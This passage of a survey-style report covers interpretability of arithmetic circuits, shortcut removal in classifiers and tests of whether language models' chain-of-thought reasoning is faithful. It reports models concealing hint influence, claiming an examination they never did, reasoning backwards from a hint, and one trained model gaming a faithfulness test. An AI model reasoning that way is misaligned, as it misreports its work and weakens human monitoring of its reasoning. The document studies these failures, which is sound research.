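1. It converts each input, a and b, into points on several circles, using the sine and cosine of the angles wₖa and wₖb. Here wₖ = 2πk/113, and k determines how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. The main network relied on k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
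2. It combines the two rotations with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
3. For each possible answer c from 0 to 112, it computes cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which is larger the closer c lies to a + b on that circle.
4. It adds up the results from the five circles and chooses the c with the highest total.

This method is correct for every pair. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. For circle k, that requires k(a + b − c) to be a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and does not divide k, it must divide a + b − c, which happens only when c is the right answer. So all five cosines equal 1 for the right answer, and all five are less than 1 for any other c.

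One circle would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. On the circle for k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. Over all five circles, with equal weights, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

The argument is about an ideal version of the method, so Nanda and colleagues also had to show that the network uses it. Sums of the cosines in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas of the predicted kind, accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network's errors larger. Keeping only those five made the errors 70% smaller, apparently because the rest was mostly noise.

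These tests cover the intermediate steps as well as the outputs and go well beyond a single faithfulness score. The part of the output that the formulas do not explain could still have made some answers wrong, but there were so few possible inputs that Nanda and colleagues could test every pair the network had not trained on. Larger tasks have too many possible inputs for this, which is one reason some researchers try to turn circuit accounts into proofs.

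Other networks may learn other methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks trained under different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms for the same modular addition. But the trigonometric method appears in more than one network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures.

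### Many partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues found nothing as tidy in general-purpose language models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, all released between 2021 and 2024. These models are much weaker than the leading ones of 2026, and in the experiments they had to answer without writing out any working.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, where the later MLP layers build up the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a high faithfulness score. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded, for example, when the first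 number was even.

Many of these rules add a little support for 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. No single rule is enough to give the answer, but together they usually make 158 the highest-scoring one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They listed rule types by hand, and a program matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type.

They then tested whether the rules matter by switching off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on calculations to which the rule applied, and fell less on other calculations. In a different test, they chose which neurons to switch off for each calculation based on the rules that applied to it. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for other rules.

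A valid method of arithmetic has to work for any two numbers, but a sum of small pushes may not always favour the right answer. Llama3-8B did get some calculations wrong. On average, more rules applied to these calculations than to the ones it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had first suspected a shortage of rules. But the total support for the right answer was slightly lower, which suggests that the rules sometimes failed to activate or pushed too weakly.

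Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule types are human categories. Sorting neurons into these types might make a more regular method look like a bag of heuristics. The models also treated numbers up to some limit as single symbols. A model that processes one digit at a time might learn something closer to the column addition taught in schools.

The two studies are compatible. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on a single operation and penalised large weights. Without that penalty, the network only memorised the training examples. The language models learned arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text.

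### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Partial rules can also combine into a correct method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the same paper in which they changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. They built a replacement for the model out of 30 million *features*, units that usually respond to something a person can name, and traced which features influenced one another on a given prompt.

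Researchers found two main paths in the model's computation of 36 + 59. One estimates the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a number near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together the paths give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method children learn at school.

The last-digit features are also active on text that does not look like addition. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the year can be calculated as 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the "6 + 9" feature was active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a "9 + 9" feature, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

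An idealised version of the method makes it possible to work out when it must succeed. Let s be the true sum and e the estimate. Suppose the model considers only the ten whole numbers from e − 5 to e + 4, and picks the one with the correct last digit. Any ten consecutive whole numbers contain each last digit exactly once, so there is always exactly one number to pick. If s is among the ten, it must be that number, because it has the correct last digit. The method therefore gives the right answer whenever

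e − 5 ≤ s ≤ e + 4

If s lies outside this window, the method picks another number with the same last digit and is wrong by at least 10.

| Sum | Estimate | Window | Last digit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 92 | 87 to 96 | 5 | 95 (right) |
| 36 + 59 | 90 | 85 to 94 | 5 | 85 (wrong) |
| 36 + 57 | 36 + 60 = 96 | 91 to 100 | 3 | 93 (right) |
| 36 + 57 | 40 + 60 = 100 | 95 to 104 | 3 | 103 (wrong) |

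The last two rows estimate the sum in different ways. Rounding one number to the nearest ten, with 5 rounded up, changes the sum by between −4 and +5. The true sum then always lies in the window, so this version is correct for all whole numbers. Rounding both numbers can double the error, and that version fails for 36 + 57. Both versions fit the description "estimate the size and work out the last digit", but only the first is valid.

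The real model's features give varying amounts of support to many possible answers rather than setting a sharp window, and the last-digit path may also make mistakes. Judging whether the method is valid would require knowing how accurate the model's estimates are across all the sums of interest, which a diagram for 36 + 59 cannot show. Still, the derivation shows that the method isn't wrong just because it is unfamiliar. The asthma rule looked wrong to doctors and was dangerous, but a teacher might object to this way of adding even if it never gave a wrong answer.

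The diagram is also only partly reliable, because it describes the replacement model, which imitates Claude imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat such diagrams as hypotheses to test by intervening on the original model. They estimate that the technique gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

### Deleting gender from a profession classifier

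In the arithmetic cases, nobody used the circuit to repair the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this with a classifier that had learned a shortcut. They worked with Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and began by breaking its activations down into features:

x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is an activation, each vᵢ is a direction that stands for one feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. For any given input, most fᵢ(x) are zero. The term b is the same for all inputs, and ε(x) is the part of x that the features don't capture. Features tend to be easier to interpret than single neurons, and circuits made of them can be smaller. On questions of grammar, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

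The classifier had to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. Marks and colleagues deliberately trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. It got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. This test shows, without reference to the circuit, that the classifier relied heavily on gender.

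The circuit for the classifier contained 67 features. Marks and colleagues looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and deleted them. In another version, they then retrained the classifier on the original biographies. The table compares the results with those of a classifier trained on correct labels for the balanced data. All figures are percentages, and the worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession on which the classifier performs worst.

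| Classifier | Profession right | Answer matches gender | Profession right in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Deleted, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

A figure of 50 in the gender column would mean that the answers were unrelated to gender. Without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, the edited and retrained classifier came close to 50 and did almost as well as the one trained on balanced data.

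The researchers could not have learned from the training data which features to delete, because gender and profession fitted the labels equally well. They could not have learned it from the faithfulness score either, since the circuit needs the gender features to reproduce the original classifier's behaviour. They decided themselves that a classifier of professions should go by what people do at work. Marks and colleagues say the trouble with signals like gender is that they are unintended, which can be true however well they predict the labels.

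Their judgements were good. As a comparison, they instead deleted the 55 features with the largest effect on predicting gender, which they identified using labels from the balanced data. Overall accuracy was the same, at 88.5%, but accuracy in the worst group was only 62.9%. However, they had chosen the shortcut, so they knew what to look for. People who did not know that gender was the problem might have done worse, although the method does not require anyone to name the shortcut in advance. Nobody could inspect the 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations that the features left out, either.

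### Attention to the text on chest X-rays

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for the component behind a shortcut like the one Kauffmann and colleagues suspected in their COVID-19 classifier. They examined ViT-Base/16, a widely used image model that cuts a picture into 196 patches and has 144 attention heads. The head that stood out, L8H10, gave 34.6% of its attention on one X-ray to a single patch with text in the corner, while an even spread would give each patch about 0.5%.

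Muhumuza and Kalenzi counted the head's behaviour as spurious if the head gave the top left corner more than twice as much attention per patch as the centre of the image. The head did this in 123 of 200 X-rays (62%) from a COVID-19 collection and in 158 of 200 (79%) from a second collection. They found similar heads in two related models.

To find out what attracted the head, they painted over the corner with texture copied from its surroundings. The head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the 123 affected images and hardly changed in the others. This is good evidence that something in the corner, most likely the text, attracts the head.

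Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested whether diagnoses depend on the head by switching it off in a version of the model that another developer had trained to recognise heart and lung conditions. If the classifier had been using the text through this head, its diagnoses should have changed more often for the affected images than for the others. They changed in 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.340). When two other sharply focused heads were switched off as well, the diagnoses changed in 9.8% and 11.7% (p = 0.532). A second classifier showed no clear difference either.

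Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the shortcut is spread over so many components that removing a few has no visible effect. That is possible. Chen and colleagues found two almost separate subcircuits in GPT-2, which shows that a network can have more than one route to the same answer. But the results would look the same if the classifiers made no use of the text. The head already behaved like this in a model trained on ordinary photographs, before it had seen any diagnoses, so the behaviour cannot have started as a shortcut for disease. The head may simply respond to sharp contrast, which was higher in the corners of the affected images. Further training on X-rays left the behaviour almost unchanged, with 121 of the 123 images still affected, but that experiment used only 200 images and measured attention, not reliance.

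A more direct test would be to give a classifier the same X-rays with and without the text and compare its diagnoses. Muhumuza and Kalenzi already had the altered images, but they report only how the head's attention changed. Their description of the head as reacting to annotations is accurate, but until someone runs that comparison, we won't know whether the classifiers rely on those annotations.

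## Written reasoning that is honest and wrong

Anyone can read a chain of thought, while tracing a circuit takes special tools and a lot of work. But a model writes its chain of thought in the same way as any other text, so the text may not describe how the model reached its answer. A reader has to find out whether the steps follow from one another, whether the answer is right, and whether the answer depended on the steps.

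A geometry problem from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* shows how a model's written reasoning can be honest but wrong. The problem asks for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is √(5² + 12²) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. Barez and colleagues then imagine adding a false hint to the prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The table lists some things a model might write, each with an invented account of what produced the answer.

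| What the model writes | What produced the answer | Do the steps follow? | Is the answer right? | Did it depend on the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The third side is 13, so the perimeter is 30." | The written calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The third side is 13, so the perimeter is 30." | Memory of a textbook answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The third side is 15, so the perimeter is 32." | The written calculation, including the slip | No | No | Yes |
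| "The third side is 13, so the perimeter is 32." | The hint | No | No | No |
| "The hint gives 32, so I answer 32." | The hint | No | No | Yes |

The two texts that end in 30 are identical, so a reader cannot tell which model calculated the answer and which recalled it. "The hint gives 32, so I answer 32" accurately reports a bad reason, because a number in a prompt does not establish a length, but a reader would at least know not to rely on the answer. The reasoning from the model that wrote 15 is equally honest, and a reader who checked it could find the mistake.

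### Does the text mention the hint?

Researchers have turned this example into a common test of faithfulness. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a typical procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a particular answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the answer in the hint.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

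The faithfulness rate is the number of kept cases that acknowledge the hint, divided by the number of kept cases.

In an early version of this test from 2023, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

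Young tested similar hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether each chain of thought presented its answer as depending on the hint. The table leaves out a sixth kind of hint, which reordered the options and rarely worked.

| Content of the hint | Cases where the model switched | Hint acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|
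| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4 |

The models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of the 10,276 cases, or 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

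All the hints pointed to wrong options, so those 7,161 chains of thought were honest and wrong, apart from a few where the official answer key may be mistaken. A model with a perfect faithfulness rate would acknowledge the bad reason for its wrong answer every time. When the hint was a stolen answer key, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale came close, acknowledging the hint's influence in 98.1% of cases. A valid reasoner would have ignored the hint, but the faithfulness rate does not reward this because it excludes cases where the model keeps its original answer. Hints swayed Qwen3.5-27B in 44.6% of attempts and MiniMax-M2.5 in 20.2%, yet their faithfulness rates were similar, at 68.3% and 73.1%.

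The rates also depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the 2025 study, 59% in a study by Chua and Evans, and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and changes to the model itself may explain why his figure is so much higher. When he used a different classifier, which accepted some keyword matches without further checks, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. It may also matter that the hints were wrong. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

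Most users see only the final answer, where models mention hints much less often than in their reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the 12 models referred to the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers.

Researchers disagree about whether a chain of thought is unfaithful if it leaves out the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it isn't necessarily. It takes chains of thought that failed a hint test, replaces each with three dots and asks the model for the answer again. If the answer changes, it counts the original text as faithful because the answer depended on it. But a model might use a hint to choose which argument to write and then follow that argument to its conclusion. The text would pass the three-dot test because the answer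 depends on it, but fail the hint test because it leaves out the reason the model chose that argument.

### Planting a mistake

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answers depend on its written steps. They replaced one sentence of a chain of thought with a version containing a mistake, let the model continue from there and checked whether the answer changed.

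In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, so it chose 4.67%. By this test the model was faithful, because it followed that reasoning to a wrong answer. If it had still answered 7.2%, that would have counted against its faithfulness.

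The researchers plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the mistake in the text, and used the area above this curve as a score. A score of 0 means the mistakes never changed the answer, and higher scores mean they changed it more often. The table gives the results for four of the eight sets of questions.

| Questions | Score | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
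|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| Logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam (LogiQA) | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model could answer 96% of the easy science questions without writing any reasoning, which helps explain why a planted mistake seldom changed its answer. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found this problem in a simpler score from the same 2023 paper, which measures how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Weak models often scored high because they preferred a particular letter, whatever the question. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the score by the share of questions on which the model picked the same letter after they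 shuffled the options. The correction raised the share of the score's variation explained by accuracy from 2.5% to 74%, so a model could look unfaithful mainly because it was good at the task.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied the effect of difficulty directly. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. It could then do one of three things:

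- follow the mistake to a wrong answer
- notice the mistake, for instance by writing "wait, the problem says 3, not 7", and recover
- carry on to the right answer without comment, which is known as silent correction or silent bypass

The table shows how often three small models followed the mistake.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
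| Exam questions (MMLU) | 22.3 | 62.8 | 2.7 |
| Harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9 | 65.5 | 16.8 |

Without planted mistakes, Gemma got 86.5% of the school mathematics right, 74.8% of the exam questions and 57.9% of the harder tasks. It followed its written steps more often on tasks where it was less able to answer correctly without them. The planted mistakes were changed numbers in the mathematics questions and false statements in the others, so the type of mistake might have explained the difference. Jia and Mu therefore also changed numbers in hard arithmetic problems, and Gemma followed 64.5% of those mistakes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a model trained to reason at length, followed fewer mistakes overall, and its rate of following them did not show the same steady rise.

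The rise for Gemma may be less steep than the table suggests. Two people labelled a random sample by hand and found that Gemma had followed the mistake in 24% of the harder tasks, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% for exam questions and 0% for school mathematics. The language model that labelled the outputs was also unreliable at distinguishing open corrections from silent ones. Of the cases where Gemma had not followed the mistake, it classified between 4% and 89% as silent, depending on the wording of its instructions.

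Jia and Mu call what they measure "load-bearingness" rather than faithfulness. If a model multiplies correctly internally and writes the multiplication down, its text is accurate, even if the model ignores a mistake that someone else later adds. Barez and colleagues warn that edited reasoning, like a photograph with pixels deleted, may make a model behave unpredictably.

Silent correction is better for users than a wrong answer, but it makes the written reasoning less useful for monitoring. An error in the reasoning may raise a false alarm, and error-free reasoning may have little to do with the answer. The written reasoning matters more on hard tasks, but a monitor has to catch a mistake before the model follows it.

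### Right answers after steps that do not follow

Models also make mistakes of their own and still reach the right answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such cases in models' solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for university students. They chose 215 problems whose answers are difficult to guess and kept only the solutions with the right final answer.

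One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c with

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

The answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an example for n = 1. For n = 2, it tried a = 1 and b = 2, saw that they didn't work, and wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n ≥ 2. The text contains no such examination. (It also contains a silent correction, since the model wrote c = 2 in its example for n = 1 but calculated with 3.)

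A real proof takes only a few lines. For n = 2, a square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3. The equation then forces a and c to be multiples of 3, and therefore b as well. Dividing all three by 3 gives a smaller solution. The same argument applies to that solution, but positive whole numbers can't keep getting smaller forever. For n ≥ 3, the same argument works with 2 in place of 3, because b has to be even, then a, then c.

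Arcuschin and colleagues call such a leap an *unfaithful illogical shortcut* if the solution relies on it without acknowledgment. They confirmed shortcuts in 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 69 correct solutions (18.8%), and in 5 of 114 (4.4%) when the model used a longer reasoning mode. The counts were 3 of 81 (3.7%) for DeepSeek-V3 and 2 of 172 (1.2%) for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning also reduced shortcuts in a pair of Qwen models, but the published rates for that pair do not match the paper's own counts.

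These steps are invalid, but they may not be unfaithful. Claude may have generalised from one failed case. If so, the written inference matches the one the model made, and only the claim of a careful examination is false. Arcuschin and colleagues restricted the search to correct answers because they thought these were more likely to involve unfaithful reasoning than simple mistakes. A model could, for example, have remembered the answer from its training data. However, the researchers also found shortcuts in problems from the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training data ended.

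Another of their checks fits the idea that the model relied on the leaps. They had Claude solve the 13 problems twice more, without the longer reasoning mode. Only five of the 17 new solutions with a leap had the right answer, compared with eight of the nine without one. If the model had already known the answers and merely included leaps in its explanations, the difference in accuracy should have been smaller. But harder problems might produce both leaps and wrong answers, and 26 solutions is a small sample.

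Arcuschin and colleagues also asked Claude to judge its own steps in a separate conversation. It called at least one step clearly illogical in all 13 solutions, which the researchers take as a sign that it was aware of the errors. But it did the same for 40 of the other 56 correct solutions, where they had not confirmed a shortcut. Its verdicts are therefore weak evidence that it knew about the errors in the 13.

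### Arguments built backwards

A chain of thought can look like a calculation when the model has started from the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in the same study that traced Claude's addition of 36 and 59. As *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes the example, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote several steps that ended in 4, including one that gave a cosine as 0.8. Tracing its internal features showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because 4 divided by 5 is 0.8.

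A calculator could show whether the cosine is 0.8, but not where the model got the number. If the hint had been correct, every step might have been correct too, and the text would still have misdescribed how the model reached 4.

Models seem to do something similar without a hint. Arcuschin and colleagues asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions in which one correct answer is yes and the other is no. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents and again answered no, in 126 of 200 attempts. Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but a model that applied either one consistently would not have written the other.

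The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was much less accurate on one question than on the other, and the errors matched its general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, the highest of the 15 models, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Some of these pairs might occur because a change in wording makes the model recall different facts. But in 18% of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts and changed only the argument, so differences in recall cannot explain them.

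### Do faithful chains of thought have better answers?

The relation between faithfulness and accuracy depends partly on how faithfulness is defined. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts a chain of thought as unfaithful if it justifies an answer the model had already chosen, or if it has a causal or logical gap. Logical gaps often lead to wrong answers, so unfaithful reasoning is likely to be less accurate on a benchmark that uses this definition.

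*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) uses a measure that does not require the steps to be correct. A strong language model first identifies which earlier steps are needed for each step and for the answer. The researchers then compare the tested model's predictions when it is given all the earlier steps, only the needed ones, or none of them. D₂ is the effect of the needed steps on the prediction, and D₁ is the additional effect of all the other steps.

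Unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

In the triangle problem, calculating the perimeter requires the step that finds the third side. If the text also included a remark that textbook answers are often round numbers, and this made the answer 30 more likely, the remark's effect would count toward D₁. With D₁ = 0.1 and D₂ = 1.9, unfaithfulness would be 5%.

To test the measure, Liu and colleagues told a model that an expert agreed with its original answer and instructed it not to mention this. On the MATH set of mathematics problems, the unfaithfulness of the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0%. The researchers then compared right and wrong answers using *Cliff's delta*. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher unfaithfulness score than a randomly chosen right one, minus the probability that it has a lower score. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B, the largest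 of the five models.

| Questions | Answer step | Whole chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | −0.124 | 0.188 |
| Harder mathematics (Omni-MATH-2) | −0.121 | 0.147 |
| Questions that combine several facts (2WikiMultiHopQA) | 0.253 | −0.181 |

Wrong answers were slightly less faithful than right ones in three of the six comparisons and slightly more faithful in the other three. The other models showed no consistent pattern either. Faithfulness was more clearly linked to uncertainty. In every model and on every set of questions, the answer step was less faithful when the model spread its probability over more possible answers, with correlations between 0.330 and 0.796.

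Even if two properties are unrelated in existing models, training for one may damage the other. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reasoning that other models can follow. They cut each chain of thought off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gave each shortened version to three "listener" models, which continued it to an answer. The original model earned a point whenever a listener's answer matched its own, right or wrong. In other versions of the training, they rewarded correct answers, both matching and correct answers, or only mentions of a hint.

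The table shows averages over four sets of reasoning questions for Qwen3-14B. The mistake score is the one from 2023, where a higher value means that planted mistakes had more effect.

| Training | Right answers (%) | Hint acknowledged (%) | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.697 |
| Agreement with listeners | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.739 |
| Correct answers | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.680 |
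| Both in one reward | 49.8 | 63.7 | 0.697 |
| Agreement, then correct answers separately | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.728 |
| Mentioning hints | 46.4 | 78.4 | 0.672 |

Rewarding agreement improved both measures of faithfulness and lowered accuracy, while rewarding correct answers did the opposite. When the researchers added the two rewards together, the reward for correct answers hardly increased during training. Training for agreement first and then adjusting the model using only its final answers worked better. A second model, Phi-4, showed much the same conflict between faithfulness and accuracy.

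Training the model to mention hints raised that measure by far the most, but mistakes planted in its written reasoning then had less effect on its answers. The model had presumably learned to pass the test without relying more on that reasoning. Agreement with listeners is also an indirect measure, because models with similar training might reach the same answer from half a text through shared knowledge or errors, whether or not the text shows how the writing model reached its answer.

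Accuracy and faithfulness may not have to conflict. Liu and colleagues took Qwen3-4B's own correct solutions, removed steps that did not lead to the answer, and trained the model on the result with an extra term that encourages each step to depend on the steps it needs. On MATH, the model got 78.8% right with 18.3% unfaithfulness, compared with 78.2% and 19.8% after ordinary training on correct solutions. Before training, the figures were 75.7% and 17.3%, so the method mainly limited the increase in unfaithfulness that came with greater accuracy.

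### Running the reasoning as a program

If a computer carries out the steps, the answer must depend on them. Lyu and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate each question into code, such as a Python program, and then ran the code to get the answer. Young calls this method faithful by construction, but notes that it does not work for questions that nobody can express in code.

The program can still misstate the problem. Suppose a model takes 12 cm to be the longest side of the triangle and writes code that computes

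5 + 12 + √(12² − 5²) ≈ 27.9

The computer runs the code correctly, and the code shows every step that produced 27.9. But the calculation is wrong, because 12 cm is one of the two shorter sides. Running the code also doesn't explain why the model wrote it. A model that had read the false hint could write a program that only prints 32.

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) uses a looser kind of execution. The model writes its reasoning as instructions, without intermediate results or the final answer. A second language model, which never sees the problem, carries out the instructions using tools such as a calculator. Yang calls the explanation trustworthy if this "blind" executor gets the correct answer.

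When GPT-4o-mini answered correctly, the executor also did in 98.1% of cases for school mathematics and 95.4% for harder mathematics. For questions that require looking up several facts, the figure was only 38.5%, because the instructions did not contain the facts. When GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly, the executor rarely answered correctly (9.6%, 1.7% and 1.4% for the same three kinds of question).

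Under this definition, an exact account of a wrong calculation can never be trustworthy, but a bad method such as adding 1 + 2 + 3 to compute 3! would pass, because the executor would get 6. A better test of whether the instructions match the model would count how often the executor reproduces the model's answers, including the wrong ones. None of Yang's measures does this.

### Checking one step at a time

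Step graders are models, or sometimes people, that judge each step of a solution. Developers can use these judgements to train a model instead of rewarding only the final answer. Young cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which this training gave better results in mathematics.

The grader that Arcuschin and colleagues used for the Putnam solutions answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, including whether the step makes an obviously invalid deduction, whether the model later takes it back, and whether the remaining steps are enough to reach the answer without it. With these questions, the grader could identify the jump from one failed case to all n ≥ 2, which checking only the final answer would have missed.

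Graders make mistakes, so the researchers reviewed the flagged solutions by hand. On the 2024 exam, they agreed with the grader in 14 of 17 cases. But even a perfect grader only checks the text against the rules of mathematics. It would approve "The third side is 13, so the perimeter is 30" from a model that had remembered the answer instead of calculating it. It would reject "The hint gives 32, so I answer 32", even though this accurately describes what the model did.

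Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using chains of thought to identify unreliable answers rather than to certify good ones. An invalid step leaves the conclusion unjustified, which is a reason to doubt the answer whether or not the model relied on that step. A chain of thought with no errors does justify its conclusion, and in mathematics a formal proof checker can confirm this without a grader's judgement. But the model may have reached the answer another way, and may do less well on the next problem.

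## Can a faithful explanation show that a model is right?

Suppose researchers have strong evidence that their explanation of a model is faithful. The best argument that this evidence could also show that the model works properly starts from the fact that benchmarks record only outputs. A model with a sound method and a model with a shortcut get the same score if both answer the test questions correctly. An accurate account of what happens inside the two models would distinguish them.

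### Faults behind correct outputs

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if its claims met three conditions. A claim must be *falsifiable*, meaning an experiment could prove it wrong. It must be *reproducible*, meaning repeated studies find the same mechanism, even for inputs unlike the original ones. And it must be *predictive*, meaning people can use it to work out what the model will do in untested situations.

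Lee and colleagues' main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The Spanish noun needs a gender and the English sentence doesn't give one, so the masculine form is a correct translation. But the model may have chosen it because it associates doctors with men. They imagine that researchers find a neuron that triggers the masculine form, in a model whose training data contained only male doctors and no other men. Sentences like those in the training data can't show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men, but other sentences can, as this extension of the example shows.

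| Person in the sentence | If the neuron responds to doctors | If it responds to men |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Active | Active |
| Female doctor | Active | Inactive |
| Male nurse | Inactive | Active |

If the neuron responds to doctors, the researchers have found a bias behind a translation that looked fine. They can also predict that the model may wrongly call a woman "el doctor" even when the sentence makes her gender clear. Lee and colleagues point out that both interpretations of the neuron could be falsifiable and reproducible. Researchers can tell which one is right only by testing their different predictions on new cases.

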